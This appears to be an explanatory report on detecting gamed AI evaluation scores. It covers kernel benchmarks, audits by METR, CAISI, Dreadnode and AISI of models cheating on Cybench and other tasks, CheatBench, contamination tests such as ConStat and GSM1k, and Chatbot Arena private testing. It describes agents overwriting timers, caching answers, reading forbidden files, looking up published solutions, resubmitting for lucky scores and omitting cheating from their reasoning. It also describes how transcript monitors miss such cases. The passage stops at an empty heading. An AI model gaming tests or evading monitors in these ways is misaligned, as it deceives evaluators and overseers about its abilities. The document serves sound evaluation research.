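A program that does nothing doesn't always look implausibly fast. A GPU needs a few microseconds just to start a kernel, and dozens of the original KernelBench tasks took little longer than that. One of them, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, took 0.013 ms. If an empty program takes 0.005 ms, its speedup on this task is only 2.6. The Stanford group later enlarged the task so that it takes 6.97 ms, which would give the same empty program a speedup of about 1,400. They did this to measure legitimate programs more accurately, but it also makes skipped work much easier to notice.

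### Wafer's 104-times speedup

Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a false speedup that began with a program using slightly too much memory. Wafer, a company that uses AI agents to write kernels, gave its agent a KernelBench task for the MI300X, an AMD GPU. The task was to multiply the inputs by a large matrix of weights, randomly set some results to zero, and convert the rest into proportions that sum to 1. The agent's program ran in 0.020 ms, a speedup of 104.89.

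The program had requested 65,792 bytes of the GPU's small, fast shared memory, 256 bytes more than the chip allows. The AMD software that Wafer was using ran the program without reporting an error, and the output was meaningless.

The output passed the correctness check because the tolerance was too loose. Each row of the output held 16,384 proportions that added up to 1, so a typical value was about 0.00006. The check accepted errors of up to 0.001, roughly 16 times that value. A program that returned only zeros would probably have passed too.

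Wafer's staff suspected that the number was wrong, and a simple calculation shows they were right. The weight matrix has 16,384 rows and columns of four-byte numbers, or about 1.07 billion bytes. The MI300X can read about 5.3 trillion bytes a second from its main memory, so it needs 0.2 ms just to read the weights, ten times the reported time for the whole program. The reference took about 2.1 ms, so no program that reads all the weights could have had a speedup much above 10.

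The staff then ran the program through their existing checks by hand, and it passed again. They found the fault only when the program crashed immediately on a newer version of AMD's software, which refuses requests for too much shared memory.

Wafer responded by adding a new guard, a determinism check. It runs a program several times with the same inputs and random seed, and rejects it unless all the outputs are bit-for-bit identical. The faulty program would now fail even on the older software, because it read 256 extra bytes of memory whose contents changed from run to run.

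A program that returns the same wrong answer every time will pass the determinism check. The check can also fail a legitimate program whose parallel parts add numbers in a different order on each run, because the rounding errors then differ slightly. Wafer could reduce such false positives by allowing small differences, but they would have to be small relative to the values in the answer, not just below 0.001.

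The agent may simply have miscounted its memory, so a company needs these checks even if its agents never try to cheat.

### Gamed programs that stay below the limit

A physical limit cannot detect a program that skips work but still takes longer than the minimum possible time. If a program that does all the work multiplies the two large matrices in 0.20 ms, one that skips a fifth of the work at the same efficiency takes 0.16 ms. Both times are above the minimum of 0.138 ms, and a 1.25x speedup would look like ordinary good engineering.

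For some tasks, an evaluator can't tell cheating from honest work by time. ReLU does so little arithmetic that its minimum time depends on reading its input and writing its output. A program that copies a stored answer from an earlier run has to read and write the same amount of data, so its minimum time is the same as an honest program's.

Shetty and Jain (2025) found that hacks in GSO, another benchmark of program speed, often produced modest gains. On average, 30% of a model's solutions were hacks, and hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of all attempts. The share of hacks fell as Shetty and Jain raised the speed a solution needed to count as a success, so a company that reviewed only the fastest programs would have looked where hacks were least common. They conclude that most of the exploits were crude tricks that could not meet a demanding target. In Chen and colleagues'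 jailbreak experiment, by contrast, the highest scores came from models that refused harmless requests.

Correctness guards have to catch the exploits that the speed limit misses. The table lists the main exploits the two Nvidia groups found, along with guards against each.

| Exploit | Guard |
|---|---|
| Store the answer during the correctness check and return it in the timed runs | Copy the inputs and change their memory addresses before each run |
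| Move work to where the timer misses it | Make the GPU finish all its work before the clock stops |
| Replace the timer or other parts of the scorer | Check before and after the run that these functions are unchanged |
| Use less precise arithmetic than the rules allow | Set a tighter tolerance for errors |
| Skip a step, or return a fixed answer that fits the test | Test on varied inputs and read the code |

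An agent that controls the timer can report any duration, including one just above the physical limit, so the guard on the timer must not depend on the reported speed.

These guards can also restrict legitimate programs. To stop agents from hiding work, Lin and colleagues forbid CUDA streams, which let a GPU do several jobs in parallel. Some legitimate programs would run faster with streams, but the researchers accept the slowdown because the large calculations in language models usually gain little from them.

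Instructions to the agent are not a reliable substitute. Hari and colleagues repeated their experiments on the weakest model, GPT-5-mini, with added instructions not to game the test or rely only on library functions. In the setup with the most violations, library-only attempts fell from 345 to 51, but attempts the reviewer labelled as gaming rose from 50 to 95. But stricter wording had almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on one set of tasks in ImpossibleBench. Hari and colleagues also saw agents find an exploit and keep using it in later attempts, much as models did in the repeated games of Wordle.

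Sometimes the task makes the correctness check worthless. One KernelBench problem multiplies two matrices, keeps only the largest number in each row, subtracts the row's average, and applies a function that turns zero into zero. Each row has only one number left when the average is taken, so the average equals that number and the answer is always zero. A program can skip the multiplication, write zeros and pass every test. Hari and colleagues admit that this could count as a valid optimisation, but they excluded the problem because agents exploited it so often.

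METR found similar faults when it re-evaluated KernelBench in 2025, and removed 43 tasks. In some, the output values were so small that a wrong answer could fall within the tolerance, and in others the outputs barely changed with the inputs. The Stanford group then repaired many of the faulty tasks and added a way to draw test inputs from several distributions. They still recommend inspecting high-scoring programs by hand, because new exploits keep appearing after they fix the known ones. Lin and colleagues do this for any program that might become a new baseline, since a gamed baseline would distort every later score on that problem.

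## What the logs of AI evaluations show

Few AI evaluations have a physical limit to check scores against, so evaluators who suspect gaming usually have to read the logs, which record what an agent wrote and did in each run. Several groups have done this since 2025 and found that many gamed runs had ordinary scores, and that the measured rate of gaming depended heavily on what they counted.

### METR's two ways of finding gamed runs

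METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) explains how METR staff searched for reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 model, using a different method for each of two sets of tasks.

RE-Bench is a set of research engineering tasks. In some of them, an agent has to make a program run as fast as possible, so a score can be implausibly good. METR's staff read the runs with anomalously high scores and found reward hacking in three families of tasks. They then read every run o3 had made in those families and found far more reward hacking, because many attempts at it had failed and so had not produced a high score.

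A failed attempt to cheat doesn't inflate the published result, but an evaluator who never sees it will underestimate how often the agent tries. The next version of the agent may make the same attempt and succeed.

The other set, HCAST, covers a wider range of software tasks. Many of them are pass-or-fail, and METR caps all scores at 1, so a successful hack scores no higher than an honest solution. On a pass-or-fail task, a pass multiplies the odds of gaming by at most 1 divided by the honest pass rate. If 0.7% of runs are gamed and honest runs pass half the time, a pass raises the chance of gaming to at most 1.4%. If honest runs pass only 2% of the time, a pass could raise it to as much as 26%. Passing runs on the hardest tasks are therefore the most useful ones to read. ImpossibleBench goes further and uses tasks that no honest run can pass.

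METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's HCAST runs. The rate on RE-Bench was more than 43 times as high, or about 30%, and on one task o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the entire scoring function, and mentions harder tasks and different supporting software as other possible causes. Differences in how METR looked for cheating may also have contributed to the gap, since staff read every run in three RE-Bench families but relied on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to read o3's HCAST output and report suspected cheating.

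METR says both the score check and the monitor had a very high false positive rate, so it used them only to choose runs for a person to read. When gaming is as rare as it was on HCAST, false alarms can outnumber real cases even with an accurate monitor.

METR also compared the two methods on the same RE-Bench runs by an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). The table shows the confirmed cases of reward hacking.

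| | Monitor found it | Monitor missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Score check found it | 2 | 1 |
| Score check missed it | 2 | unknown |

The score check found three of the five known cases, the monitor found four, and two were found by both. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two samples. The same method gives an estimate of 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 cases in total, so both checks would have missed one. This assumes that the checks miss cases independently, but both would probably miss a failed hack that the agent did not describe openly, so the true number could be higher. Five cases are also far too few for a reliable estimate. The score check found two of the monitor's four cases, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. METR concludes that it may have significantly underestimated the amount of reward hacking and calls its monitor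 crude.

Evaluators can't always tell from a log whether a model broke a rule deliberately. One RE-Bench task allowed agents to use only a few operations, and models often got very high scores by using forbidden ones. METR left this task out of its list of tasks with reward hacking because it could not tell whether the models had broken the rule to raise their scores or had forgotten it. The high scores were still invalid, and they would count as gaming in the sense used here, which does not require intent.

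In a pilot project, OpenAI ran METR's classifier on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3, along with the model's private reasoning. OpenAI then gave METR the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR confirmed that the flagged cases contained reasoning about reward hacking. Ten random cases are too few to show how much the classifier missed. Even if none of them involved reward hacking, up to about a quarter of the remaining queries could have.

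The base rate of cheating also depends on who takes the test. METR pays people to attempt its tasks and rewards high scores, yet it knew of only one person who had cheated in the way the models did. A few others had cheated in simpler ways, such as starting their clock late.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even when an evaluator detects cheating, it may be unclear how to correct the score. METR (2026) had this problem when measuring the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. R&D World reports three estimates of the model's time horizon based on the same runs.

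| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

The rule for counting cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate is 50%. Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times, succeeding honestly three times, failing honestly three times and cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those runs and 70% if the evaluator counts cheating as success. The same ten runs could therefore put the time horizon below, at or above 20 hours.

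Each rule for scoring runs in which the model cheated assumes something different about how the model would have done if it had been unable to cheat. Counting those runs as failures assumes that it would have failed every time, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have succeeded every time. Discarding them assumes that it would have done as well as in its other runs, which is unlikely if it cheats mainly when it is stuck, as most models did in Roth and colleagues' games.

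Discarding results also leaves less data. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR lost results from some of its most informative tasks this way. The 71-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so both of the higher estimates depend on extrapolating far beyond the longest task.

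The estimate of 11.3 hours is a safe lower limit only if METR found all the successful cheating. Any cheating it missed still counts as honest success and makes the estimate too high. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would be an enormous advance. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR still reported the problem.

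Rerunning the affected tasks with the loopholes closed would avoid having to choose between the three rules.

### Cheating rates from 0.3% to 37.1%

Three audits of Cybench, a security benchmark, found very different rates of cheating. Cybench contains 40 tasks from past hacking contests. In each task, an agent must find a hidden string of text, called a flag, by breaking into a system or analysing a file. People have published solutions to many of these tasks online, so an agent with internet access may look up the answer.

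Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST, reported the lowest rate in November 2025. They found successful cheating in 0.3% of CAISI's past logs from Cybench, a security benchmark, and describe this as a lower bound. The same method gave a rate of 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, another security benchmark, where several models found loopholes in the same few tasks.

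For *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved it, the highest rate among the studies covered here. They also cite the Meerkat study, published in April 2026, which found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%).

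| Audit | Cheating counted | Share of passes | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Passes that resulted from cheating | not given | 0.3% |
| Meerkat | Passes obtained from published solutions or by overwriting tests | 3.4% | not given |
| Dreadnode | Passes with any sign of cheating | 37.1% | 15.4% |
| Dreadnode | All attempts to cheat, including failed ones | – | 33.0% |

CAISI's figure is a share of all runs, including failures. Measured the same way, Dreadnode's rate is 15.4% (78 passes in 506 runs), which is about 50 times CAISI's rather than more than 120 times.

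Different definitions of cheating explain some of the remaining gap. CAISI counted a pass as cheated only if the solution came from cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a web search that named the contest or task, even if it found no answer. An agent that searched, found nothing and then solved the task honestly would still count as having cheated. The 3.4% and 37.1% figures both cover only passes, so failed runs cannot explain the difference.

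The models differed too. CAISI found successful cheating on Cybench only by o3 and GPT-5, which it describes as more recent and more capable models, and most of Dreadnode's models were newer still. Both audits included DeepSeek-R1-0528, and neither found that it solved a task by cheating. This is weak evidence that the audits agree, because the model passed none of Dreadnode's tasks in the runs without a warning. Dreadnode also gave its agents dedicated web search tools, while CAISI's agents had to reach the web through general programming tools.

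Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators may have found less cheating because their instructions already discouraged it, but this does not seem to explain CAISI's low figure. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that its instructions had not told models to avoid looking up solutions to Cybench tasks. CAISI still counted these lookups as cheating because its *Background* defines cheating by what the evaluator intended to measure, not by what the model understood.

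In Dreadnode's experiment, an instruction to solve the tasks legitimately cut the share of passes involving cheating from 37.1% to 14.7%, and a warning of automatic failure cut it to 5.9%. Kouremetis (2026) writes in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Every Model Cheats*, that instructions increased cheating by four models. The paper treats such increases as no larger than normal variation between runs.

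The audits also inspected the logs differently. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, CAISI had three language models rate each log and kept cases with an average confidence of at least 5 out of 10. People then checked each successful case. Kouremetis and colleagues also started with a language model, but found that it overlooked evidence in logs of more than 100 messages. They added a program that searched for telltale text, had the model reconsider when the two disagreed, and asked a person to settle any remaining disagreements.

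Missed cases alone probably don't explain the gap. CAISI would have had to miss about 98% of successful cheating for a true rate of 15.4% to appear as 0.3%. By comparison, a detector in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) missed 9 of 38 hand-labelled hacks. The choice of models, the web tools and the broader definition are more likely explanations, but nobody has varied them one at a time.

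### High scores and clean scores on Cybench

In Dreadnode's runs without a warning, the highest-scoring models cheated in about the same share of their passes as the rest. The four models with the most passes cheated in 28 of 77 (36%), and the other 18 models cheated in 50 of 133 (38%). Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, with 20 passes, and cheated in five of them. GPT-5.4 had only ten passes but cheated in eight. An upper limit on scores would have sent Claude Opus 4.6 to review instead of GPT-5.4.

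Kouremetis and colleagues recommend that evaluators report the solve rate, which counts only passes without signs of cheating. Like METR's usual rule, this metric treats every cheated pass as a failure, so it can greatly underestimate what a model can do. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 tasks when it wasn't warned against cheating, but only 8 of those passes showed no signs of cheating. When the instructions told it to solve the tasks legitimately, it passed 20, and the audit found no cheating in any of them.

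The average solve rate rose from 26.1% to 36.0% with that instruction, compared with an original pass rate of 41.5%. The models could apparently have solved many of the tasks on which they cheated. The instruction could also have led models to cheat in ways the audit missed, in which case the true rise would be smaller. Each model attempted each task only once under each instruction, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can change a model's result by about four tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's clean passes rose from eight to 20, well above that estimate.

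The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested on its own security tasks attempted to cheat. Its report, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), gives the rates as lower bounds because AISI's transcript monitor may have missed cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In Dreadnode's experiment, the same model attempted to cheat in 56.5% of runs without a warning and 8.7% with the strictest warning. A cheating rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the tasks and instructions the model was given.

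AISI also reports a case that the score would not have revealed. Its staff had accidentally made a task impossible, and a model tried so persistently to get around the problem that it set off a security alert. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, so a transcript monitor has to examine their actions as well as their explanations.

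### Small gains from repeated submissions

An agent can also raise its score by submitting the same work repeatedly until one submission scores well by chance. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, saw this in automated research runs in 2026. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked on a research problem, typically for about 16 hours, and submitted their results for scoring. The scores appeared on a shared leaderboard.

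In one run, the agents had to teach a model groups of invented concepts without damaging its general coherence. The best score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The logs showed that one agent had decided that noise dominated the score, then made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row.

Another run went much worse. The agents had to improve a blog post arguing for a given claim, and a language model scored it. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, and all the agents had ended up resubmitting it to try to get a higher score by chance. Arcadia's staff told them to concentrate on the research, but the agents still seemed to put the score first. A second run with a different Claude model and no intervention went much the same way. The staff acknowledge that asking for evidence on only one side of a question may have encouraged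 this behaviour.

Suppose a solution deserves a score of 60 and the scoring adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten identical submissions will score about 61.5 on average, and the best of 150 about 62.6. No reasonable acceptance band would flag gains this small. Over 150 submissions, the best score would rise four or five times by luck alone, so a chart of it would look like gradual progress. About half of those rises would come in the first 15 submissions, so long gaps between later rises are a weak sign of noise.

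Counting attempts reveals the problem. If the company with the coding agent keeps every submission, it can group nearly identical ones and average their scores. The average of ten scores for the same solution has a standard error of 0.3 points, so the agent's repeated attempts help the company estimate the true value of 60. A leaderboard that uses this average gives the agent no reason to resubmit.

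The company can also rescore the winner, but the new test has to suit the source of the noise. If a judge gives different marks to the same text, another round of judging is enough. If the agent tried many random seeds until one suited the held-out questions, the winner will do equally well on those questions again, so the company needs new questions to reveal the false gain. Resubmission was also the most common form of cheating by Chen and colleagues' automated researchers. Overall, cheating was detected in 2.4% of their methods.

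Arcadia's staff found many of these episodes by copying an agent's conversation partway through a run and asking the copy about its goal. A second model judged how well the agent's stated goal and behaviour matched what the researcher wanted. The staff used sudden drops in this rating to choose which logs to read. They warn that an agent could lie when questioned, and AISI's results support that caution. The ratings are therefore more useful for choosing logs than for clearing an agent of suspicion.

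In Arcadia's most successful run, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training, and their score reached its maximum almost immediately. With no higher score to pursue, they devised harder tests and used them to improve their methods. The agents acted in roughly the same way when the run was repeated. This is only one task, but it suggests that the chance to keep raising a score may have encouraged the gaming in the other runs.

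### Comparing models on the same temptations

The audits of Cybench cannot rank models reliably, because each used different instructions and definitions. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) gave nine AI agents the same opportunities to cheat in ten categories of work. Each task makes clear that the user expects honest work, and most contain a planted clue to a forbidden shortcut. For example, an agent in a geography contest might have to work out where a photograph was taken, while a file elsewhere on the computer contains the coordinates. An agent that notices the clue is counted as cheating only if it tries to read the file.

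Phan and colleagues avoided obviously impossible tasks because an agent might reasonably try to repair a broken test. They counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall rate, at 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 77.9%. However, most agents' rates varied widely between categories.

| Agent | Overall | Mathematical research | Knowledge work | Software engineering |
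|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 100% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 52% | 100% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 55% | 15% |

A company that read only GPT-6 Sol's software engineering logs would have found no cheating. The overall figure weights each category equally, regardless of how many runs it contains, so it is not the share of runs that involved cheating. The sycophancy category measures how far a user's opinion shifts the agent's probability estimates and does not count cheating attempts.

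Cheating rates also depend on the agent software used to run the model. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated at an average rate of 41.6% with its developer's agent software and 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. GPT-6 Astra's average hardly changed, but its rate fell from 90% to 50% in mathematical research and rose from 25% to 57.5% in board games.

Two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the planted clues than three newer models from the same developers and acted on fewer of those they found. AISI and Dreadnode saw no clear relationship between capability and cheating, but the models they compared were mostly closer in age. An evaluator who estimates the base rate of cheating from old logs may therefore underestimate it for a new agent.

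Agents that said they suspected an honesty test did not cheat less. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, but opened the file in its next action. A monitor that relied on the agent's stated intention would have recorded this run as honest.

CheatBench could help an evaluator set a starting estimate of the base rate of gaming, but it can't be used to correct a score because it doesn't measure how much cheating raises scores. In the earlier example, a failed held-out test multiplied the odds of gaming by nine. Starting from the overall CheatBench rates, that failure would raise the chance of gaming to about 53% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 97% for Grok 4.7. Both figures are probably too high for an ordinary evaluation, which has fewer deliberate temptations to cheat. For a coding agent, the two models' software engineering rates, 0% and 15%, are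 a closer guide. But the 0% apparently comes from only about 20 tasks, so the true rate on such tasks could be as high as 14%.

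## AI benchmark scores checked against a second measurement

Outsiders can rarely read the logs behind a published benchmark score, but they can often measure the same ability in another way. A real gain should remain when the questions are new, a loophole is closed or a different test measures the same skill, just as real learning in Texas should have raised scores on the audit test as well as the state test. It is hard to decide how much the score should change even without gaming, because no two tests are equally difficult.

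### Predicting one score from another

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) compares a suspect model with a group of reference models from reputable developers, both on the original benchmark and on a second benchmark that tests the same skill. A model that ranks in the middle of the group on the second benchmark should also rank in the middle on the original.

Let F(x) be the share of reference models that score x or less on the original benchmark, and G(x) the same share on the second one. For a model that scores s on the original and r on the second:

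expected score = F⁻¹(G(r))

excess = s − expected score

Here F⁻¹ converts a rank back into a score. In the paper's example, a model scores 60% on the second benchmark, and reference models of the same rank score 37% on the original. The model scores 72% on the original, so its excess is 35 points.

Simply subtracting an agent's score on one test from its score on another can hide a false gain. Suppose five reference agents take a public test and a new test, each with 100 bugs, and the new test turns out to be easier.

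| Rank | New bugs | Public bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 30% | 15% |
| Fourth | 45% | 30% |
| Third | 60% | 45% |
| Second | 75% | 65% |
| Highest | 90% | 85% |

A sixth agent scores 60% on the new bugs and 63% on the public ones. An agent that solves 60% of the new bugs should solve only about 45% of the public ones, so this agent's public score is 18 points higher than expected, even though its two scores are close. On tests this small, chance would typically produce an error of seven or eight points, so an evaluator would need more bugs to be confident. ConStat estimates this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both the questions and the reference models.

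Dekoninck and colleagues call any such excess "contamination", whatever its cause. Here the term is used more narrowly, for only one possible cause of the excess. Another is choosing, from many versions of a model, the one that happened to score best on the benchmark.

The second benchmark determines which kinds of gaming the test can find. Rewording the original questions exposes a model that has memorised their exact text. New questions of the same type also expose a model that has learned the original answers well enough to get the reworded questions right. A different benchmark of the same skill can expose a model that has adapted to one test's style, but it can also flag a model that happens to suit that style without any gaming.

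To test ConStat, Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately trained models on benchmark questions. With new questions as the second benchmark, ConStat flagged 60 of the 61 models, and the one it missed had gained only about 5 points. It was less effective with reworded questions, flagging 41 of the 46 models trained on the exact questions. These figures do not measure how often ConStat wrongly flags models that were not trained on the benchmark.

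The researchers then applied ConStat to popular models and found an excess of about 8 points for Mistral-7b-v0.1 on GSM8k, a primary school mathematics test. Three of the top small models on a public leaderboard had an excess of about 9 points on the same test. The leaderboard listed thousands of models, so choosing from the top may explain part of their excess.

ConStat measures inflation only relative to the reference models. If contamination has raised every model's score by 10 points, none of them will show an excess.

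### New questions of matching difficulty

The reference models matter less if the new questions are as hard as the old ones. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tried to match the difficulty of GSM8k with GSM1k, a new set of 1,205 problems.

People wrote all the problems without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8k examples and had to write a new problem that took a given number of steps to solve. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded problems where the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed every quality check. The researchers then dropped 170 of these so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8k.

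Two tests checked whether the new problems were comparable to the old ones. When annotators saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. The new problems were therefore probably no harder, so a model that did much worse on them likely had an inflated score on the old ones.

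The largest drops were about 8 points. Most Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. With this many questions, chance could easily produce a gap of two or three points for a single model, so a drop across a whole family is stronger evidence than a small drop in one model.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the strongest models may also have been trained on GSM8k, but could still solve new problems of the same difficulty. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not fall on the new problems, and Mistral is unlikely to have excluded GSM8k from only that model's training data. The best models also scored above 95% on GSM8k, which left little room for contamination to inflate their scores.

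Phi-2 lost 6 points on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, so a fall did not mean that a model had learned nothing. ConStat estimated a much larger excess for Phi-2, 36 points on GSM8k, when the second benchmark was MathQA. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the difference in format was responsible, because models had to choose an answer immediately on MathQA but could write out their reasoning first on GSM8k. The much smaller fall on matched questions supports that explanation. A company that used MathQA as its only guard metric would have greatly overestimated the false gain.

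A more recent comparison sets a model's results on questions its developer has seen against its results on questions the developer has not seen. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs in late 2025, five of them among the 20 that OpenAI had not seen.

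If access made no difference and the two groups were equally hard, about three of the eight solved problems would have come from the unseen group. The result is therefore no evidence that access helped. It makes a large advantage unlikely, but eight problems are too few to rule out a small one.

### Answers left in the repository

Evaluators can sometimes close a loophole and rerun the old questions instead of taking the time to write new ones. In January 2026, the developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, an open coding model, claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs that engineers had screened for faulty tests and unclear descriptions. aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* explains that the developers had used outdated software images, which let the model read later changes to each project, including the official fixes. When they repeated the test in the benchmark's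 official environment, the score fell to 76.2%.

The first score corresponds to 407 solved bugs and the second to 381, a fall of 26. The model may have looked up fixes for more than 26 bugs, since it could have solved some of them without help. Other differences between the two environments may also have changed the score. This is one comparison by the model's own developer, so it is a poor guide to how far other agents' scores would fall.

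The copied fixes would have passed held-out tests, but outsiders found the problem by examining the model's behaviour. They did so after the developers published the records of their runs, according to a Hacker News commenter, who took that openness as a sign of an honest mistake.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives 80.9% as the best score by February 2026. The claimed score was only half a point higher, well within any reasonable acceptance band for a new leading model, so a check on its size would not have flagged it either.

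Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes preventing this by deleting later project history, as Beam's developers did, and blocking network access. The agent may still reproduce a fix from its training data.

### Broken tests and the apparent ceiling

By early 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly. OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, wanted to know whether the models or the tests were causing the slowdown. It examined 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

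They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). Some tests required a detail that the description never mentioned. For one problem, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a working fix that used another name failed. Other tests required work beyond what was described. One description mentioned a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also required fixes for two others.

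If an honest agent could never pass those 82 problems and all the others were sound, the highest score it could reach would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, which is close to the record of 80.9%. An evaluator who assumed that 100% was possible would mistake the slow progress for a limit of the models.

The ceiling is only approximate because an agent might guess the required name. But OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning mentioned a setting that the task description did not require and correctly linked it to a later version of the software. The model had apparently learned this from the release notes.

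Those 31 passes add 6.2 points to the score on the full benchmark. The record had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, so contamination on this scale could account for all of that improvement, though OpenAI does not show that it did. A nearly impossible task can still reveal gaming that an ordinary one cannot, much like the planted tasks in ImpossibleBench.

OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, with up to 15 attempts to draw out details. All three reproduced specific details of some official fixes. This is good evidence that they had seen those fixes in training, but it does not measure how much their scores rose as a result. ConStat, by contrast, estimates the size of the excess but does not identify the cause.

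OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced an entire official fix. OpenAI acknowledges that SWE-bench Pro has faults too, so a company that switches to it still has to estimate its ceiling.

Repairing a test can raise scores without any change in the models. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the original FrontierMath problems and released a corrected set in June 2026. All the models' scores rose, but their ranking stayed much the same. Claude Fable 5's score on Tier 4 rose by about 10 points to 88%. Comparing a new model's score on the corrected set with an older model's score on the original would therefore overstate the new model's progress.

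### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. There is no answer key. The organisers convert the votes into a score using a method similar to chess ratings.

In April 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version of the model instead of the released one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged the results. If the published score belongs to a different version, testing the released version provides a second measurement.

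*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. The researchers found no private tests by university laboratories.

To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. If the published margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, so chance could easily produce the 17-point gap. Among 27 equally good versions, the highest score would exceed the average by about 20 points through luck alone.

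Real differences between versions increase the advantage. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. They also simulated the effect of private testing. The direction of the bias is much clearer than its size, because they give inconsistent figures of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

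New votes would remove the luck from the winner's score, but only a different kind of test could show whether the model won because Arena voters like its style. In one such test, Singh and colleagues added Arena data to a model's training and measured its win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test that closely tracks Arena rankings. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. These other tasks served as guard metrics, and the small improvement on them suggests that much of the gain was specific to the Arena.

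Most of the lead researchers on Singh and colleagues' team worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena leaderboard and believed the organisers had shown its model to too few users. The team's identical-copy experiment doesn't depend on that complaint. The team first raised its concerns in November 2024. The next month, the organisers published a policy promising to treat models consistently, but Singh and colleagues say they continued to see unequal sampling. They recommend that the Arena publish every score, including those from private tests, so that readers can correct for the number of versions tested.

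### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

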